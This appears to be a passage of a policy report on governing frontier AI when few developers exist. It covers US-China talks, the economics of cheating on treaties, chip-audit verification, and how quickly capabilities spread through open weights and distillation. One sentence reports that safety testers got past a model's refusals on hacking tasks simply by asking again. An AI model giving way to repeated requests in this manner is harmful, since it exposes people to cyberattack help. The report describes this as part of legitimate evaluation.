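| Nobody | Weeks 50, 51 and 54 | None |
| The leader | Weeks 56, 51 and 54 | 1 week |
| The first two | Weeks 56, 57 and 54 | 4 weeks |
| All three | Weeks 56, 57 and 60 | 6 weeks |

If only the leader delays by six weeks, the world gains one week and the leader loses its lead. If all three companies delay, the world gains the full six weeks and their ranking stays the same. This is a good argument for coordination, which is much easier among three companies than 30. But it also shows why one refusal can do so much harm, and why companies willing to slow down might want a law that covers their competitors. Anthropic's delay may still be worthwhile if it makes the company's next model safer, a benefit that the AI Futures Project's timing estimate does not measure.

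### Is it enough that companies agreed?

Twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders on September 16 to ask for binding federal standards. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), which also signed it, the groups welcome the companies' recent steps toward transparency but object that the companies decide how far these go. The groups want the government to set the standards, require independent audits, and preserve states' right to go further. Girish Sastry, lead author of the 2024 paper on governing AI through computing power, also signed.

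The Trump administration prefers cooperation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the White House on the day of the accord, praised working with AI companies over regulating them. BGR called the voluntary framework in the June order "a workable starting point". Voluntary steps have advantages. Anthropic had evaluators inside the company about a month after Amodei's essay, whereas Illinois's audits won't start until 2028. Companies can also revise an agreement as models change, while a law may keep an outdated definition for years. A company might also be less willing to give the government a model without safeguards if it expected the government to use the results against it.

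These are good reasons to welcome voluntary steps, but they don't make binding rules unnecessary. Voluntary promises are weakest when keeping them would hurt the company, for example if it finds a serious problem a week before its main competitor releases a new model. The critics are therefore right about enforcement, and the signatories have partly conceded the point. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, and all six companies accepted that their accord might one day become law.

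Governments have probably got more from a few firms than they would have got from many, mostly in speed and access. CAISI's staff can test most of the leading American models, and the president could gather the main developers in a single meeting. But a small number of developers only makes a legal power easier to use, and someone still has to create the power. The EU's AI Office could send formal questions to developers within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model with a letter. If Congress leaves the Illinois law in place, from 2028 some of the companies that now choose to let evaluators in will have to accept audits.

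## Would an international agreement need only a few states?

An agreement to limit frontier AI could start with just two states, because the frontier developers and their close followers are all American or Chinese. Two governments can negotiate more easily than 190. But either could end the agreement on its own, and each would have a lot to gain by cheating. So an agreement between two rivals probably needs better inspections than most treaties have.

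### Bargaining between two states

An agreement between two governments involves one bilateral relationship, while an agreement among 60 involves 1,770. Each of the two can also aim its spies and satellites at a single rival. Neither can expect to benefit from the other's restraint without restraining itself, because the other will probably stop cooperating as soon as it finds out. In a group of 60 equal states, the others may not change course if one quietly carries on as before.

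In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He compared AI favorably with nuclear technology because many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each item on the main international list of sensitive nuclear-related dual-use goods has 6 to 59.

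Needing only a few states also makes an agreement more vulnerable to a single refusal. Suppose 60 states each produce a sixtieth of some pollution. If one refuses to cut back, the other 59 can still eliminate about 98% of it. But if American laboratories paused for two years and Chinese laboratories six months behind them did not, the pause would delay dangerous AI by only about six months.

Each government also cares about its position relative to the other, so an agreement that would make both safer can still fail. Suppose American models are four months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries agree to cap development at today's American level, China reaches it in four months and the United States loses its lead. If both freeze development, the United States keeps its lead for as long as the freeze lasts. If both halve their speed, China needs eight months to reach today's American level.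 The United States would probably prefer the freeze or the slowdown, and China would probably prefer the cap, even if both were equally eager to reduce the danger.

### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating if nobody notices, loses 20 if somebody does, and gets 0 if it is honest. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p on average, or 10 − 30p, so the state expects to benefit only when p is below one third. In general, cheating has no expected benefit if the chance of detection is at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

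Catching a third of cheats might be realistic for an ordinary trade rule. But some people in both governments may think the first country to build much more capable AI will gain a decisive military or economic advantage. The table shows how the agreement's requirements change as the potential gain grows.

| Gain from undetected cheating | Detection rate needed if the penalty is 20 | Penalty needed if inspectors catch one cheat in three |
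|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 20 |
| 100 | 83% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 2,000 |

Penalties can only be so large, especially between nuclear powers. A state that cheated and won a decisive prize might also be able to ignore sanctions, so violations have to be detected early enough for sanctions to work. If inspectors catch 90% of violations but catch a fifth of those too late, the useful detection rate is 72%, which is too low to deter cheating for a prize of 100.

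A state is harder to deter from cheating when it fears that its rival is cheating. Suppose a state with the original payoffs thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is secretly cheating, and that it would lose 50 if left behind. Its expected payoff from honesty is then −10 instead of 0. If cheating would remove that danger, cheating is the better choice whenever 10 − 30p is greater than −10, so the detection rate has to reach two thirds to deter it. Good inspections both discourage cheating and reassure a state that it can safely be honest.

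Inspectors have more time to discover a long project. If they have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project each month, they have a 72% chance of discovering one that takes a year, but only a 27% chance if it takes three months.

### Checking a rival's training runs

The largest training runs would be very hard to hide. Belfield projects that if compute keeps growing at its past pace, a frontier run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Analysts using satellite images can already find much smaller sites, such as Huawei's data center at Horinger.

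Belfield suggests that auditors get regular usage reports from the largest data centers, because an outside view of a building doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. In one scheme he describes, the auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the reports were accurate.

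Checking a small random sample of chips can reveal a large violation. Suppose a country has 2 million registered chips and secretly uses 100,000 of them for a forbidden run. If auditors check 60 chips at random and can always recognize one used in the run, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

This works only for chips on the register. A site with 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the usual American threshold. Those chips would be about 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate for the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The site would draw roughly 30 megawatts, so it would be much easier to disguise as an ordinary industrial site than one drawing 5 gigawatts. To find it, inspectors would need records of where chips went after they left the factory, as well as spies or whistleblowers.

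Other violations would be hard to detect even with a complete register. A laboratory could split a training run among several sites. It could also disguise reinforcement learning as ordinary use by customers, because chips spend much of their time generating text in both cases. Better algorithms are probably the hardest problem, since researchers can develop many of them with small experiments and then reach the same capability with a smaller run. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less convincing if algorithms improved a lot or if developers could easily spread training across distant sites.

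Governments may also reject inspections because the data centers hold trade secrets, and perhaps military ones, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing them. Belfield wants research and pilot projects to develop inspection methods that don't leak this information.

### Four designs

Belfield models one of his designs, an inspection agency, on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and another, a bargain over chips, on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft treaty in 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats of sabotage instead of a treaty. It was written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of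 Scale AI.

| Design | Who has to take part | What they would accept | What happens to a cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's inspection agency | States with frontier developers, then others | Common safety standards, monitoring and eventually data center inspections | Other members find out |
| Belfield's chip agreement | States that make advanced chips, and states that want them | Certified AI regulation in return for chips | It can't import advanced chips |
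| MIRI's treaty | The United States and China first, then others | A ban on large training runs and some AI research | Sanctions, and possibly the forced shutdown of facilities |
| Sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Nobody has to sign | No attempt to dominate rivals through AI | Rivals sabotage the project |

Belfield's agency would set safety standards, check that companies met them and help other countries share in the benefits of AI. He responds to the objection that states don't agree on the danger by arguing that many already treat frontier AI as a security problem and that testing will settle more of the disagreement. His answer to the objection that software is too intangible to inspect is that training needs enormous physical equipment, even though the finished model is easy to copy. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA itself failed, since most assessments find that it has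 been very successful.

His second reply is the most convincing. The first is weaker now because it relied partly on President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force.

The chip agreement would give states a reason to accept the inspections, because those without an AI regime certified by the agency couldn't import the best chips. This would work well on a country with no other source of chips, but the main country it would have to influence is China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought China was probably many years behind. If both are true, China is willing to give up foreign chips even though it still has a lot to gain from them.

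MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/500 of what Grok 4 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need monitoring. States would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and would ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing models.

The low limits leave room for error. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small hidden site couldn't do much without far better algorithms. But under the treaty, governments would lose much of the benefit of having few companies to watch. Many universities and businesses can afford more than 16 H100s, and governments would have to monitor scientists to enforce a ban on certain research. Two states could sign such a treaty, but they would then have to inspect much of their own economies.

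Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI, it would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with attacks on data centers. Each state would expect this response, so neither would try to dominate. Hendrycks and his coauthors think the great powers are already in roughly this situation.

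States wouldn't have to trust each other under this plan, but a state can't sabotage a run it hasn't found, and it may have trouble telling a bid for dominance from an ordinary new model. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran later installed many more. An attack on a data center could also start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest reducing these risks with measures that make the plan look much more like an agreement: making clear in advance which projects would provoke which response, building data centers far from cities, and agreeing to inspections.

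### The ozone treaty and the nuclear treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. The treaty could take effect once 11 states had ratified it, if they accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption. Members then restricted trade in CFCs with non-members and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to alternatives. Every UN member state eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of ozone-destroying chemicals.

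The Montreal Protocol supports starting with the few states that matter most and using trade and money to bring in others. But the payoffs from cutting CFCs were unusually favorable. American officials estimated that cuts would benefit the United States even if no other country made them. DuPont could sell substitutes, whereas an AI laboratory that stops training larger models has no obvious substitute to sell. And no country expected to dominate the world by secretly making CFCs, as one might by secretly training advanced AI.

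Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The six-year delay before the rise was reported was acceptable because the gas does its damage slowly. A secret training run would leave no such evidence in the air and might be over in months.

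Nuclear nonproliferation is a precedent with higher stakes. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is one reason the number is so low, along with American security guarantees and pressure on suppliers. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members promise to work toward disarmament.

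Having few nuclear suppliers helped limit the spread of weapons but did not stop it. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, which led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group and coordinate their controls. Pakistan still built a bomb with the help of stolen centrifuge designs, and the engineer A. Q. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Inspectors also failed to find Iraq's secret weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War because they concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. IAEA members later agreed on stronger inspection powers. Both problems would be worse for AI inspectors, since copying model weights is easier than building centrifuges from stolen designs.

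The NPT also let five leading powers keep their weapons and mainly restrained everyone else. An AI agreement of this kind could stop new countries from reaching the frontier, but it wouldn't slow the United States or China. A better comparison for an agreement that would slow them is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-based medium-range missiles. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors watching. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and the treaty ended.

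### What the United States and China did in 2026

The two governments discussed AI several times in 2026, but as of early December they have announced no limits on training, inspections or penalties.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic. They don't ask for an immediate slowdown. They argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical means or institutions to slow the whole frontier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

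The statement is good evidence that people close to the technology take the danger seriously. It provides much less evidence about whether China would cooperate, since none of the first 20 signatories listed works for a Chinese developer.

The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and another in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry described the New York dialogue as the first under the countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Bessent hoped the two sides could agree on the main dangers, such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups. Trump was less ambitious. On the day he met President Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but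 that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

After that summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But the Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, uses "AI" throughout.

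The channel could be useful if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also wouldn't expose a secret training run, because it is for incidents that a government chooses to report.

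Bessent expected the November session to cover more. In a November 10 speech, he said the United States and China would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods would be a sensible first step, since it requires no inspections and gives up little military advantage.

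It is unclear whether this session took place. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but mentions no separate dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced one. Officials may have held it privately, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced it.

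The clearest result from Shenzhen concerns the military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua reported only a general remark by Xi about human control. Whatever its exact terms, the agreement covers how armies use AI and does not limit what laboratories can train.

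Trump also told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he opposed global regulation that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi sounded more willing, although it is easy to call for coordination when the other side is unlikely to agree.

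The rivalry continued. The United States released its new rule on renting chips abroad three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent argued afterward that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who thinks farm trade is a much easier subject for the two countries than AI or chips.

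Having only two main parties has made it easy to arrange meetings, but it hasn't yet produced the kind of agreement that the few-actors argument would need. However, this round of talks is only a few months old, and the first IAEA safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

### The other states

A deal between two countries would affect every other country, and some of them could block or weaken it. An agreement that relied on controlling chips would need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, because of their roles in the chip supply chain. Any country with enough electricity could also host laboratories that wanted to escape the limits, unless the two main parties denied it chips.

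Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so they are more likely to ask for a share of the benefits. Before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, the French organizer called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a scheme to pay for computing in developing countries, and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards. For similar reasons, Belfield's proposed agency would have a duty to share benefits. China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Two months later, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

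In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. These let smaller countries take part in the discussion but give them no power over American or Chinese laboratories. The EU has more influence because its AI Act applies to any company that sells models there, and it can enforce the Act without waiting for a treaty.

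## How fast does the leverage fade as capabilities get cheaper?

Rules for a handful of developers can contain a dangerous capability only while nobody else has it. As costs fall and more developers can build it, a government could lose its leverage over any given dangerous capability while keeping its leverage over the newest models.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to classify photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because a dollar bought more computing power and better algorithms needed fewer operations.

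Each year, developers can reach a given level of model performance with less spending on training compute, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They can also achieve higher performance with the same spending, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect.

They illustrate this with a large AI developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom ever spends more. The large developer reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then, the large developer has moved on to capabilities the others cannot afford. In reality, the leaders' spending has also grown much faster than anyone else's, which extends their lead. The lead shrinks only where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can no longer improve them much.

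### A billion-dollar capability

Suppose, for illustration, that a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train, that six developers can afford it, and that the cost falls threefold every year. After three years, the cost has fallen by a factor of 27, to about $37 million. If the number of developers who can afford the model rises in inverse proportion to the cost, that number grows from six to 162.

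The assumption about the number of developers matters as much as the rate at which cost falls. If the number grew only with the square root of the fall in cost, there would be about 31 developers after three years. The real number depends on how many organizations have budgets of each size and how many of them want such a model.

If better algorithms account for the whole fall in cost, then three years from now a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP will be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would then not cover models as capable as some trained today with about 27 times that much compute.

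Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. That is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Yet the model scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as Grok 4, which used roughly 86 times as much compute half a year earlier. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI suspects that the model was inefficient for its size, so this comparison probably exaggerates the usual rate of progress.

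### How fast costs really fall

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found algorithms becoming two to six times more efficient each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses annual growth factors of about 3 for algorithmic efficiency and 1.3 for the computing power a dollar buys. At those rates, training a model to a fixed capability becomes about 3.9 times cheaper each year. The table applies this range of rates to the billion-dollar model.

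| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after three years | Developers able to pay, if 6 can today | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $125 million | 48 | 10.0 |
| 3 times | $37 million | 162 | 6.3 |
| 3.9 times | $17 million | 356 | 5.1 |
| 6 times | $4.6 million | 1,296 | 3.9 |

The rate is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and estimated that they improved by anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale. Comparisons between individual models vary just as widely. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4's score 21 months later with about a sixth of the compute, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. But an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with about an eighth of the compute. One likely reason is that companies copying a recent breakthrough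 can catch up faster than algorithms improve in general.

Small developers may also benefit less than the averages suggest. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023, and both help more at larger scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates such advances from those that help at any scale. A laboratory with few chips because of export controls can still use the advances that help at any scale.

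Running a model of fixed ability seems to be getting cheaper even faster than training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price per token may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold fall in the price of AI in a year. These savings help anyone who already has access to a model, but not someone who still has to train one.

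### How far behind are the followers?

Capabilities have often become widely available within months of first appearing at the frontier, because some developers publish their models' weights. If everyone had to train their own models, governments might have years to prepare for a new danger.

Raschka's 93 days is one of the shorter estimates of the lag. Epoch AI's average is four months if an open-weight model is treated as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favors open models, estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete.

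*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cybersecurity tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, the model performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag through most of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months.

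It isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind, though it used a different set of tests.

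The same lag in months can also mean a larger gap in ability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. A model four months behind is therefore nearly twice as far behind in ability as it would have been in 2023.

Not everyone can run an open-weight model as soon as it comes out. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100s. A small company could rent that many, but a hobbyist would have to wait for a smaller model. That wait may be short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models that fit on consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less.

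### Five ways to lose leverage

Rules for a few firms can slow some kinds of diffusion much better than others.

| How a capability spreads | Cost to a follower | What rules for a few firms could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Falls every year | Make laboratories protect their research | Others can discover the same methods |
| Cheaper chips | Falls more slowly | Restrict whom chipmakers supply | Permitted buyers still benefit |
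| Distillation | Several times lower | Make laboratories check customers and limit bulk use | Copying can look like ordinary use |
| Released weights | Only the cost of running the model | Require tests before release, or forbid some releases | Nobody can recall a published model |
| Theft | Only the cost of running the model | Set and inspect security standards | One failure is enough |

Laboratories already have commercial reasons to keep their algorithms secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Secrets still spread when researchers change jobs, and knowing that something is possible helps others work out how to do it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release,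 according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Rules that required more secrecy would slow the spread of these secrets a little, but would also make it harder for outsiders to study the models.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can take little data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, while the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation can make up for some, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Small copies can also be much weaker than the original. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics test, a copy with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

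A rule against distillation would need to cover only the few laboratories whose models are worth copying. These laboratories could identify large customers, watch for suspicious patterns and share warnings. But a determined copier could spread its requests over many accounts, so the surest protection is to sell the best model only to trusted customers or not at all.

Publishing a model's weights shortens the period of leverage more than anything else, because others can use the model without paying the billion dollars to train it again. Safeguards do little to slow this. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

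Only a few companies publish weights close to the frontier, so in principle rules for a few firms could gain the most time by restricting these releases. If all of them kept their most dangerous models private, and nobody stole one, followers would have to train their own. But most of these companies are in China, and the United States hasn't restricted its own. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A ban would also have drawbacks, because open-weight models let hospitals or banks keep their data private, and some safety research needs access to the weights.

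Security rules are a better fit for regulating a few firms, because only those firms hold the weights thieves most want. Pilz and colleagues say competitors, governments and major terrorist groups might try to steal them. Unlike a limit on publishing, good security doesn't require a company to change its business, and leading laboratories already want it.

### Will small models catch up anyway?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if they keep spending far more than everyone else, because each further increase in compute improves a model by less. A "meek" model is one that a developer trains or runs on a small budget.

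Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their formula is L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is the training compute in FLOP, adjusted for better algorithms. The loss can't fall below 1.7 with any amount of compute. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, chips improve by a factor of 1.4 each year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8.

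Under these assumptions, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 in a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the leader is spending about $336 million, and the small developer is still spending $1,000. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which rules can target a few developers. After that period, governments would have to monitor many more people or regulate something other than compute, such as data or research breakthroughs.

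The assumption about spending still looks reasonable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. The assumption also matters less than one might expect, since slower growth would only make the gap smaller. The date of the peak is less certain, because with an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three.

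Other assumptions are more doubtful. The leaders keep many of their best algorithms secret, so the two developers wouldn't benefit equally. The model also assumes that everyone's AI systems learn to predict the same fixed body of human text, but much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that aren't in the text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether their conclusion holds in that case.

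Models with similar loss may also differ greatly in what they can do. If one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 95%, they look almost equal on a one-step test. On a task with 100 steps and no chance to correct mistakes, the better model succeeds about 37% of the time and the other about 0.6%. Gundlach and colleagues similarly calculate that leaders keep their advantage longer on tasks with more steps.

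Their evidence is mixed. The best models at a given running cost have moved closer to the overall leaders, but the gap between the leaders and the best models of a fixed size seems to have stayed the same or grown.

### Could AI research widen the lead?

Leaders could gain an advantage by using their own models to do AI research, a possibility Pilz and colleagues raised in 2023, when models could not do much of it. In April 2026, Epoch AI described this advantage as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. A laboratory with the best models and the most chips can run more automated researchers than its competitors and use a new model for research long before anyone else has access to it.

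This would widen the lead, but it wouldn't necessarily keep older capabilities scarce. Suppose AI research cuts the leader's training costs fivefold a year, while followers' costs still fall threefold. After three years, the leader can train the equivalent of the original billion-dollar model for $8 million, and followers can do it for $37 million, as before. If the leader's discoveries leak, or followers use AI to make their own, the model becomes cheap sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automated research could quickly reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

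The two predictions can both be partly right. Cheap models may soon be good enough for almost everything people do with AI today, including some dangerous things, while the leaders gain abilities that nobody else has. So far, the measured lags fit a persistent lead better than convergence. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. But most of these models come from well-funded laboratories, so we can infer little from them about what someone with $1,000 will be able to train.

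### Does the danger depend on the level or the lead?

Some risks depend on the absolute level of a capability. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it doesn't become safer when another laboratory builds a better one. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. The same applies to a model that its developers can't control. For these risks, rules for the leading developers can delay the danger and give warning of it, but they protect less as soon as others can train, download or steal a capable enough model.

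Other risks depend on having better AI than one's rivals, as a state would need to dominate others militarily or a company would need to outcompete everyone else. A small advantage can be enough in direct competition. In financial trading, for example, a slightly faster firm can take most of the profit. Cheaper models for everyone don't remove these risks unless they also close the gap, so rules for the few leaders stay relevant as long as they are ahead.

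Cyberattacks fall partly into each group. A defender with a better model may find a weakness before an attacker does, but fixing it takes time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. The best closed models were more than half a year ahead of GLM-5.3, but that lead could not protect users still waiting for the update.

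## What can be done while the frontier is still concentrated?

If leverage over a dangerous capability lasts only months or a few years, governments and companies can use that time to build protections that will still work afterward. For example, a laboratory whose new model can break into hospital computers could warn hospitals and help them fix their systems before cheaper models can break in too.

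### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when the capability is widely available.

Toner distinguishes frontier targets, such as tracking the most advanced models, from fixed-capability targets, such as keeping novices from ever getting help with smallpox. She compares controlling a fixed capability as its cost falls to controlling nuclear weapons if building one took less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

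She therefore thinks indefinite non-proliferation is the wrong aim for preventing misuse, since it would become more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly points out that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and could be enforced only because weapons need enriched uranium. But Toner also disagrees with supporters of open models who stop at this objection, because the danger remains even if controlling access fails.

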